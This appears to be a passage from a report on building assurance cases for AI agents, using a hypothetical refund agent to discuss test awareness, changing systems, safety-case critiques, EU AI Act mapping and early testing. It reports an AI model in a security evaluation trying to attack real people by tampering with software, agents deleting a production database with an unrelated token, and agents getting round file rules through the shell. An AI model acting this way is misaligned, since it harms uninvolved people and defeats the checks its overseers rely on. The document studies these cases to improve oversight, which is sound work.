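Bad behaviour in a test is also informative when the model believes that nothing is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. If the refund agent tries to bypass the gate during a test, the shop should not excuse it because the agent knew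 it was a test.

More realistic tests help. When Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, three measures of test awareness came within 2.6 times their rates in ordinary use, much closer than with traditional evaluations. The shop can also measure the effect of awareness by giving the agent 400 dishonest refund stories, half of them with an added sentence identifying the request as a fraud test. If the agent proposes an undeserved refund in 30 of the 200 plain stories and 10 of the 200 labelled ones, awareness clearly affects its decisions. The true effect may be larger, because the agent may already suspect that some of the plain stories are tests. If the two figures are similar, the shop learns less, because either awareness makes no difference or the agent had already recognised all the stories as tests.

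### When the system changes

The case for release 41 may not hold for release 42. Huang defines the system under assessment as the model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment together, and treats a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment. No evidence carries over without a separate argument that it should. For the refund agent, those arguments might lead to these conclusions:

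| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Replayed requests, live recovery trials, rates of bad proposals | Boundary tests, single-use permissions |
| A limit of $250 instead of $100 | Tests around $100, approvers' accuracy on the old mix of requests | Lost-reply trials |
| A fifth tool | The list of hazards, attempts to bypass the gate | Tests of the payment service's idempotency keys |
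| A payment service that keeps keys for 12 hours instead of 24 | Trials with late retries | Boundary tests, approvers' accuracy |
| 200 requests a day instead of 100 | Recovery time, approvers' accuracy | Boundary tests, single-use permissions |

The boundary tests remain valid for a new model because the gate's code has not changed and never calls the model. If the gate also used a risk score from the same model, this argument would not hold for the score. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which engineers had checked a test oracle only against the previous version of a system, and the requirements had since changed slightly. Without knowing how the oracle worked, nobody could tell whether it would give correct verdicts under the new requirements, so they gave the old evidence no weight.

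The software does not change in the last row of the table. Comparing 200 refunds at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, and the full recovery would take eight hours. If the assurance case omitted the figure of 100 requests a day, nobody would have a reason to re-examine it.

Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases assume engineers can freeze the approved configuration, which the shop cannot do with a model that another company hosts. They propose software that updates the case automatically with each round of testing and monitoring, and a separate tool for regulators or other outsiders to check it. This would keep the evidence current but could not show whether the argument still makes sense. For example, if fraudsters learn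 that the shop rarely questions claims below $100, every test may still pass while the losses grow.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, suggest recording, for each defeater, what should cause somebody to examine it again. They derived 16 items for such a record from 46 publications. A shortened card for the refund agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Approvers miss undeserved requests when busy |
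| Source | 60 seeded requests, release 41 |
| Result | Caught 28 of 30 early in the day, 20 of 30 after 20 cases |
| Response | Limit of 20 cases per approver per day |
| Remaining doubt | The true early rate could be as low as 79% |
| Examine again if | The limit, the approval screen or the staff change, or claims between $90 and $100 double |

The rise in claims just below $100 is worth including as a trigger because it would show that customers had changed their behaviour even though the shop had changed nothing. Somebody still has to think of such triggers in advance, and Gohar and colleagues criticise existing continuous assurance methods for relying on this.

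Automated tests of a new model may take an hour, but 60 seeded requests could take weeks to pass through the queue. Until those slower results arrive, the shop can make a smaller claim. It might limit the new model's refunds to $1,000 a day and require approval for every refund above $25, then restore the old limits once the results are in. The staff must have enough time to handle the extra approvals, or the shop will have reason to doubt the approvals instead.

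### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The best-known criticism of safety cases is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the aircraft's maker, had prepared a safety case for it only a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, and he called the real one "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as just paperwork to complete.

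In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also objected that most publications on safety cases explained how to write one, and hardly any tested whether safety cases worked.

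The shop could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake. A year without an incident would make the refund agent seem safe even without a sound assurance case, and the employee who writes the case may be the one who wants to launch the agent.

Defenders of assurance cases usually recommend independent review, which is sensible but can fail. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had supported BAE Systems' work without reading BAE's reports. Bloomfield and Rushby add that outside reviewers usually see the design only occasionally and late, when it is expensive to change. They recommend looking for defeaters at every step. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the same approach, with counter-cases to organise the search. This largely meets Leveson's objection, because writing a counter-case means trying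 to show that the system is unsafe. However, it works only if the writer really wants to succeed, and a team can produce weak defeaters as easily as weak hazard lists.

There is still little evidence on whether assurance cases are effective. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees relied mostly on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and doubted numerical methods. In a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the benefits that supporters claim. Neither study compared similar projects with and without an assurance case, so neither can show that the cases prevent accidents. The evidence for defeater cards consists of two case studies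 by their designers. Filling in 16 items for every doubt could also become the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised.

For a system as small as the refund agent, the case should fit on a few pages. The shop can test its reviewer the way it tests its approvers, by planting faults in a copy of the case. It might replace a test report with one from release 40, delete the only test of the daily total, count 30 runs of one story as 30 independent trials, or cite a log with an hour missing. A reviewer who signs off the copy without finding any of these faults probably hasn't checked the real case properly either.

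## Matching the evidence to laws and standards

The assurance case supports the shop's own claims, but a regulator or a business customer may want to know whether the refund agent meets a particular law or standard. The shop can find out through audit mapping, which means doing four things for each clause:

1. Split the clause into duties that somebody can test.
2. Attach evidence to each duty.
3. Record how strong the evidence is and what it leaves out.
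4. Name a person to verify it.

One clause of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, deals with stopping a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's text on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For the refund agent, a map of that clause might look like this:

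| Duty | Evidence | Strength | Gap | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can stop all payments | They did so in the last recovery drill | Direct | Nobody has tried it at night | A manager who did not run the drill |
| The stop leaves no refund in an unknown state | The payment service's records after the drill | Direct | The drill interrupted only 20 refunds | The shop's accountant |
| Staff know when to stop payments | Attendance list from a training session | Partial | Nobody has tested them with an unannounced fault | The head of customer service |

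Evidence is direct if it tests the duty itself, and partial if it tests only part of the duty or something related. The third duty matters, though it is easy to overlook. Knight Capital's losses grew while its staff searched for a fault in a system that was still trading.

A badly worded duty can make weak evidence look strong. *Article 15*, a guide to the Act's article on robustness by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check on whether a company has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A company whose system failed every test could truthfully answer yes. The shop should include the required result in the duty, for example "no duplicate payments in 300 trials".

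Who checks a mapping also matters. Saxton (2026), in *EU AI Act*, compared the Act with Saxton's own recommended controls for companies that use AI. Of 31 items in the Act, the controls met 17 directly and 13 in part, and Saxton left one out of scope. Saxton sensibly rates the confidence of each match and names the checker, but Saxton did the checking, one day after drafting the map with AI assistance. The map also compares only documents, so a direct match does not show that any company has carried out the control.

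### Deciding where a duty belongs

Some duties do not suit a gate. In April 2026 Koch proposed a method for assigning each duty to the system's design, to a runtime check (one that operates while the agent is working), to a person or to a later audit. It begins by rewriting the duty as seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the rule that a person must approve refunds above $100, the items would be:

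| Symbol | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The refund agent |
| x | The type of action | Issue a refund |
| r | What the action affects | The shop's money |
| φ | The condition | The amount is above $100 and up to $1,000 |
| δ | The decision | Send for review |
| ε | The evidence | An approval that names the person, the time and the exact refund |
| o | The accountable owner | The head of customer service |

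The daily cap needs a separate entry because its condition is different. If the shop cannot fill in a row, the duty is still too vague to test. A missing owner is especially worrying because nobody is responsible for noticing when approvals stop working.

Koch then considers whether software could enforce the duty while the agent runs. A duty is a good candidate if:

- somebody has to prevent the harm before the action happens
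- software can read the necessary facts in advance
- the rule is precise
- applying the rule takes little social or ethical judgement
- a mistake would be hard to undo
- the log would show clearly what the check did

Koch applies this to a purchasing agent that compares suppliers' prices and drafts orders.

| Requirement | Suitability for a runtime check | Where Koch puts it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
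| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | Design and a runtime check | Record of the supplier lookup, the verdict and the order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | A runtime gate | Approval with the requester's identity and the time |
| The agent can reach only the systems it needs | High to medium | Design and runtime permissions | List of permissions, access log and refused actions |
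| Supplier rankings are fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design, audit and human review of exceptions | Audit reports and a list of exceptions |
| Somebody can attribute and replay every change | Medium to high | Runtime logging and later review | Complete trace |

The third requirement would have helped PocketOS most. Koch points out that a list of approved suppliers is much easier to enforce if the agent starts with only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

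The method gives a less clear answer in mixed cases. Suppose the refund agent must not promise a customer money it has no power to pay. Software can check each message before it goes out, but it has to interpret ordinary language to find a promise. Koch's criteria have no weights, so one reviewer might choose a runtime check and another an audit. Koch's default for ambiguous duties is to involve a person, but sending every message for approval would soon overwhelm the shop's reviewers. A reasonable compromise would be to send only messages that mention more than $100 for review, although this would miss a promise to "refund the whole order".

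Koch presents a design method with one worked example, but has not tested whether different teams using it would reach the same assignments or build safer agents. Koch also relied on public summaries of the ISO standards, not their full clauses. The method is therefore useful as a checklist for a design meeting, but completing it is not evidence that the agent complies with any law or standard.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

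The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties on testing, logs and oversight cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

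The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, and paying refunds to shoppers resembles none of them. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers could buy on credit, the shop would have to reassess whether the agent is high-risk.

If the shop has customers in the EU, at least two duties probably apply to it already. Article 4, which Saxton includes in the map, requires organizations to make sure that the people who run or use AI for them understand it well enough. It is one of the Act's general provisions, which European Parliament Research lists as applying since February 2025. The attendance list from the shop's training session would be partial evidence of compliance. The second duty requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with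 people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The EU did not postpone this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. A shop that built its own agent would be a provider, because the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name.

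The high-risk articles are still a useful checklist. The table summarises Article 14 and the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 12*, *Article 15* and *Article 17*. The supporting standards come from *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg by Portail Qualité.

| Article | Main duty of a high-risk system's provider | Supporting standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system before release | prEN 18228, a draft |
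| 12, record-keeping | Make the system able to log events automatically throughout its life | prEN 18229-1, a draft |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | prEN 18229-3, a draft |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make the system accurate enough, and resilient to faults and attacks | prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, a draft |
| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for testing, changes, records and responsibilities | EN 18286, in force |

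Authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the duties that standard covers. A standard is harmonised once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The two bodies published EN 18286 in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. European Parliament Research found that the other standards were still in development as of that month.

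EN 18286 covers only the provider's quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." Providers still have no harmonised standard for logs, human oversight or resilience to faults. Logging may be the closest to having one. In June, Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international logging standard had reached its final draft, while the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on it.

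**Risk management.** Article 9 suits statistical evidence well because it requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The shop would therefore need to choose its figures, such as 68% for approvers and 1% for duplicate payments, before running the tests. But the article concerns risks to people, while the shop's limits mainly protect its own money. An agent could stay within $5,000 a day and still refuse more valid claims from customers who write poor English, which none of the shop's tests would detect.

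**Record-keeping.** Article 12 requires less than the shop's own records provide. It lists the log entries in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. For other systems, the logs have to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system operates. The article does not mention tamper-evident logs or recomputing a verdict. It uses "traceability" to mean following what the system did, not linking each requirement to its test.

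The article may still require more than an ordinary system log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The shop's record of the $240 refund shows who approved it and when, but not whether that person opened the photographs. The shop could easily log that too, but the entry would not show whether the person looked at them carefully.

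**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. An approval button alone does not prove that they can. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had one but blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Seeded requests are much better evidence because they measure what approvers catch. Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

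The gate has some support in the Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose but create no duties. One recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, recommends, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This closely matches the earlier test for a real limit.

**Robustness.** Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backup and fail-safe plans. A recital, in a copy from the German consultancy DATUREX, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation outside certain boundaries, as a gate that fails closed does. The recovery drill therefore fits the article well, but it provides no evidence about accuracy or attacks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for standards, so a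 provider will need separate evidence for each.

**Quality management.** Article 17 concerns the provider's organization more than any one system. Providers need written procedures that state, among other things, which tests to run and how often, how to manage changes, and who is responsible. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, divides the article into similar elements. A passed drill shows that somebody followed the procedure once, but the schedule of weekly trials and quarterly drills, with their results, would be much stronger evidence that the provider follows it regularly. Small companies may use simpler procedures, but they still have to reach the level of protection the Act requires.

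### Voluntary standards and supplier reports

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. An independent body can certify that an organization meets them. Portail Qualité lists a companion standard for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. A certificate may reassure customers, but it does not create a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

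NIST, the US government's standards institute, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups recommended outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policy, "map" covers the system's context and risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to risks. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework.

NIST has also begun work specific to agents. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a draft on agents' identity and authorisation, both of which Koch cites. NIST is right to tackle these two subjects early, because the PocketOS agent caused its damage with a token meant for another job. The draft sets no binding controls that an auditor could test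 the refund agent against.

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, chiefly self-driving vehicles. The American safety organization UL first published it in 2020. The manufacturer has to write a safety case, and an independent assessor has to check it. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate. The refund agent is outside its intended scope, but of these instruments, its method is the closest to the shop's assurance case.

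A SOC 2 report covers only the service that the supplier chooses, whether it assesses the design of the supplier's controls or their operation over time. It always includes security, but availability and the correct processing of transactions are optional, so anyone relying on a report should read its scope first. If the shop had bought its agent, the seller's report might cover data centres and staff passwords without mentioning the refund gate.

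| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 | Law, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | An AI system |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Law, from the same date | The organization that provides the system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | An organization |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | An organization's handling of its AI systems |
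| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A product |
| SOC 2 | Voluntary, though customers may demand a report by contract | A supplier's controls over a service |

Three American state laws have limited relevance here because they apply to large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover matters such as safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. An audit of the company that made the refund agent's model might reveal something about the model, but it would not test whether the shop's gate blocks a $1,200 refund.

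### A map for the refund agent

The shop is not required to follow any of the high-risk or voluntary instruments, so this map shows how far five pieces of its evidence would satisfy them if it chose to.

| Evidence | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | UL 4600 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate tests | Partial: Article 9 requires tests, but for risks to people | Partial: one example of the shop's testing | Direct: covers whether a system can fail safely | Partial: could support one claim in a safety case | Partial: support the design, not months of operation |
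| Seeded approvals | Direct: Article 14 requires effective oversight | Partial: one example of checking staff | Direct: covers the assessment of human oversight | None: concerns products that work without human supervision | Direct, if they continue throughout the period |
| Rollback drill | Direct: Article 15 requires resilience to faults | Partial: one example of handling a fault | Direct: covers recovery from errors | Partial: could support one claim in a safety case | Direct, if the report includes availability |
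| Decision replay | Partial: Article 12 requires logs, not replay | Partial: shows that the logs are usable | Partial: helps to establish accountability | Partial: helps to investigate incidents | Direct: repeats the gate's checks on records from the whole period |
| Trace links | Partial: Article 17 requires orderly records | Partial: connect requirements with test documents | Partial: connect risks with responses | Direct: connect the safety argument with its evidence | Partial: help the auditor find records |

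These marks are judgements, and an assessor could reasonably change some of them. The rollback drill's "direct" mark applies only to the part of Article 15 about faults. ISO/IEC 42001 is marked "partial" throughout because it concerns how the organization works, and each test result is only a sample of that.

The map also shows that none of the five pieces of evidence, however strong, establishes that customers are told they are dealing with an AI. The duty to tell them probably applies to the shop today. A tester could fill this gap by starting 20 conversations on each channel the agent uses and checking that the notice appears every time.

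### The limits and uses of a complete map

One test can serve as evidence for several clauses. The trial that discards a reply after payment supports Article 15, NIST's guidance on recovery and a SOC 2 report on availability. Reusing the trial saves work but adds no new evidence. If its oracle had been accepting duplicate refunds, all three entries in the map would be wrong. Anyone judging the map should therefore count the separate tests behind it rather than the cells marked "direct".

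A complete map also doesn't show that anybody chose the right risks. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the German standards body's page on the draft standard for Article 9, says that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the draft does not specify acceptable levels. A shop willing to lose $500,000 a day could set that as its limit, test it thoroughly and fill in every row. The refund agent's map would also look complete if nobody had noticed the problem with resetting the daily total at midnight.

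A certificate for a management system is even weaker evidence about a particular agent. Koch warns that an organization can satisfy a governance framework while its agent lacks meaningful runtime controls. A hosting company could have excellent policies, trained staff and regular audits, and still offer a route like Railway's that deletes a database without confirmation. Under the EU AI Act, assessors following the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* examine the provider's quality management system separately from the AI system's technical documentation.

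Mapping is still worth the effort if the shop identifies its hazards first rather than deriving them from the clauses. Comparing the evidence with an outside list can expose omissions that the shop's own staff would miss, such as the AI notice, possible unfairness to customers who write poor English, and a test of when staff would stop payments. A few days' work on the map could lead to better tests, even if no regulator reads it.

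A map also makes the evidence easier for outsiders to use. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, contrasts assurance cases with the older habit of treating governance as a check-box exercise after the fact. It argues that a well-organised case helps independent auditors because everyone can find the claims and evidence in one place. If the shop links its map to its assurance case, an auditor who starts from Article 14 can find the seeded requests, see that busy approvers caught only 20 of 30, and decide whether the limit of 20 cases a day is an adequate response.

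The shop can also use these links to find what to recheck when something changes. If it redesigns its approval screen, the map shows that the entries for Article 14, the NIST framework and SOC 2 need new measurements of its approvers. If the EU changes Article 14, the shop can find the duties it derived from the old wording and check whether its existing tests still cover them.

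## Whether early evidence prevents late surprises

A late surprise is a fault or a gap in the evidence that an earlier test could have revealed but nobody found until the final review, launch or operation. PocketOS had one when an agent deleted its database with a token that everyone there thought could only manage web domains. A new trick that fraudsters invent in the refund agent's second year does not count, because no earlier test could have included it.

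Many engineers recommend writing claims about a system, and tests for those claims, before building it. The reasoning is plausible, but less evidence supports it than one might expect from its popularity.

### What early tests can expose

Early checks expose requirements that nobody can test. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, gave the example of a system that must answer queries in "real time". Two engineers could read that differently and discover the disagreement only when the system was finished. A limit of two seconds for a given type of query leaves much less room for argument. Boehm argued that later work builds on the wrong reading, so correcting it late means redoing design, code, manuals and training material.

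The refund agent's daily cap has the same weakness. Because the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay out $10,000 in ten minutes. A tester who has to write down the required verdict for a refund at 00:01 would notice this before anyone had written the gate.

Missing logs are worse because some can't be repaired. Nobody can check that a person approved every refund above $100 before payment unless the software stores the time of each approval. If the shop notices the gap after a month of real payments, it can start storing the times, but it can't recover that month's.

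Early tests also reveal actions that can't be undone. Anyone writing a rollback test for each of the agent's four tools will be reminded that a sent message can't be recalled, so messages need a delay before they go out. Adding the delay after launch would protect later customers, but not one whose address the agent had already sent to a stranger.

### A schedule for the refund agent

The shop could gather its evidence in five stages and set the condition for leaving each stage before it begins.

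| Stage | What the shop tests | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether every limit has a number, a test and a log entry, and every tool has a way to undo or offset its effects | Somebody who did not write the rules can state the required verdict for every test case |
| Simulation | The gate, simultaneous refunds, lost replies and a full recovery, all on a test account | No forbidden or duplicate refund, and recovery within four hours |
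| Shadow running | The agent's proposals on real requests, while staff make the decisions and software blocks its payments and messages | Complete records, and the agent would have paid at most 25% of undeserved requests and refused at most 5% of valid ones |
| Limited release | Real payments of up to $1,000 a day without approval, and approval for every refund above $25 | For 30 days, the shop's log matches the payment service's records, and approvers catch at least 68% of undeserved seeded requests |
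| Full operation | Weekly automated trials and a recovery drill every three months | Return to limited release after a duplicate refund, a payment without a verdict or a change of model |

The managers have to choose the percentages for shadow running. A single target for agreement with staff would mislead in the same way as overall accuracy, because if 8% of requests are undeserved, an agent that paid every request would score 92%.

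The design stage catches one problem, since the shop's estimated recovery time is longer than the four-hour limit. The managers can deal with that before anyone plans a launch around the four-hour figure.

Each stage also leaves something untested. No money moves in shadow running, so a month without errors doesn't show how the agent handles lost replies. Customers don't see the agent's messages, so shadow running also doesn't show how they would respond to a refusal. The limited release tests both, with a smaller possible loss than a full release.

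The assurance case can grow along with the system. At the design stage it would consist mostly of claims without evidence, and the shop would add evidence as results arrived. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, applied a similar idea to several developers of self-driving vehicles. The method compares a developer's argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed, rates the supporting evidence, and lets the developer revise the case during development. Wagner reports that this helps to identify gaps early, which is useful but does not show that the vehicles had fewer problems later.

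### Whether late repairs cost more

The best-known argument for early testing is that faults found late cost far more to fix. Boehm plotted repair costs from projects at TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs, and they rose steeply from the requirements stage to operation. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" as expensive as doing so at the requirements and design stage. They put the ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and said that a good architecture could lower it even for large ones by confining each repair to a small part of the code.

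In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied newer projects and found that delay had no consistent effect on how hard issues were to resolve. They also examined the sources of the belief that it does. One paper had cited nine, of which only Boehm's 1981 book drew on real project data. The others included invented examples and a pen-and-paper exercise.

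| | Boehm's curve | Menzies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Mainly large systems from the 1970s | 171 mostly small and medium projects, 2006 to 2014 |
| Measure | Relative cost of a repair, without a clear common unit | Minutes of work per fault |
| Latest stage | Operation | Acceptance testing, before delivery |
| Result | Up to about 100 times the early cost | Usually no clear difference, and at most about three times |

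In the newer projects, a requirements mistake took a median of 13 minutes to resolve at the first requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing. For a coding mistake, the figures were 10 and 13 minutes. Menzies and colleagues calculated these times by dividing the total work in each review or test by the number of faults it dealt with. This method tends to overstate the time needed for late faults, since a long test may find only a few, which makes the absence of a large increase more striking.

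The result is stronger evidence against a hundredfold increase in repair time in these projects than against a twofold one, because repair times varied enormously and the statistical test ignored small effects. Every project also used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent early reviews, and the teams removed 44% of faults before coding. The study therefore compares early and late repairs within careful projects and includes no careless ones. Menzies and colleagues did not consider how serious each fault was, and they leave open whether the old pattern still holds in high-assurance software.

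Both sets of figures measure the effort of repairing a fault but leave out the harm it does before the repair, which matters most for an AI agent. Correcting the daily cap might take 15 minutes whether it is done before or after launch, which would fit the newer study, but after launch the shop could lose $10,000 before the fault was corrected. For a payment agent, the case for early testing depends mainly on that harm.

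### Late-cycle churn

Weapons programmes provide the most detailed accounts of late surprises. *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, uses the term "late-cycle churn" for the scramble to fix a significant problem discovered late in development. The term came from a company that GAO staff visited.

The Army's THAAD missile, designed to destroy incoming missiles, failed eight flight tests in a row and took eight years to develop instead of four. GAO traced several of the failures to problems that ground tests could have revealed. The makers had sent many parts, including the seeker that finds the target, for flight testing without first testing them on the ground. The Army also bought 6,700 cargo trailers before tests showed that they damaged the trucks pulling them.

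The successful companies GAO visited first tested each component alone, then all the components together in a controlled setting, and finally the whole product in realistic conditions. The refund agent's schedule follows much the same order. Boeing had assigned 300 engineers to deal with problems found late on its 747-400 airliner. On the 777-200, it tested all the main components together in a laboratory under simulated flight conditions and cut changes, errors and rework by more than 60%.

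These are good examples of the mechanism, but they don't measure how well it works in general. GAO chose companies known for good results, so its sample would omit any company that tested early and failed anyway. Boeing also invested heavily in computer-aided design for the 777, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from testing.

The weapons cases also suggest that early knowledge may not be enough. Managers overruled testers on THAAD, the DarkStar drone and the Navy's SLAM-ER missile because of pressure over money or deadlines. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because it often exposes a plan that was unrealistic from the start. Testing sooner helps only if somebody is willing to change the plan. If the shop has already promised to launch its agent before Christmas, the managers may treat a failed condition as a formality.

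Twenty-five years after its first report, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most weapons spending still largely lacked the practices it had recommended, such as involving testers early. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year. The average expected delivery time grew from about 10 years in 2019 to 12 in 2025, but most programmes were not required to test early, so this increase is not evidence against early testing.

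### What reports about agents can show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports that directly concern AI agents, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 come from GitHub, where developers report faults. Agents had done confirmed harm in 158 of the reports. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

Some of the faults look like late surprises. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell, which could run almost any command. An agent that could not open a file with the built-in tool could print the file's contents from the shell. A tester could have found this in minutes by trying both routes.

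Problems with user review, a factor in 105 reports, are harder to find early. Most of those users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. A half-hour trial before launch would probably not reveal this, because testers would not yet be tired of approving requests. This is one reason to measure approvers again during the limited release.

Like the public reports of failed recoveries, these reports cannot show how often agents fail. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Gemini in 32, which may only mean that more people used Claude Code or complained about it. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully undone, but people are more likely to report a permanent loss than a file they restored in a minute. Most importantly, a fault that an early test prevented produces no incident report. The reports can therefore suggest which tests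 to run, but not how many failures those tests would prevent.

Reports can also be wrong about the basic facts. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company had supposedly given the agent access to its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported the same day that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing about an agent. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the claim as disputed from the start.

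Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found that a human error deleted the show, a backup failed, and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. TV4 was investigating itself, but its findings are better evidence than anonymous sources. Anyone collecting agent failures from that week's headlines, such as *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), would have counted a case that probably had nothing to do with agents.

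The loss is still relevant to rollback, whoever deleted the files. If the backup had been unusable for months, one trial restore in the summer would have exposed the fault. If it broke in the same week as the deletion, an earlier trial would have succeeded.

### A comparison that would test the idea

None of this work compares AI-agent projects that gathered evidence early with similar projects that did not. The closest result comes from an IBM study of ordinary programming, which Boehm cites as fairly well controlled. In that study, inspecting designs and code before testing saved 23% of programmers' time during the coding phase and reduced errors in operation by 38%. This supports early inspection, but the programs were not autonomous.

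A direct test would give many teams the same model, the same total budget and the same brief, such as building the refund agent. Half the teams, chosen at random, would write their claims, tests and log requirements before any code. The others would spend the same number of hours on assurance after finishing the agent. Independent testers would then put every agent through a final review and a simulated month of business, using cases that no team had seen.

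Judges who did not know each team's group would decide which faults an earlier test could have revealed. The main result would be the share of teams with at least one serious late surprise. The researchers should also record the money lost, the time to launch and the number of valid refunds refused, since a team could avoid surprises by building an agent that hardly did anything.

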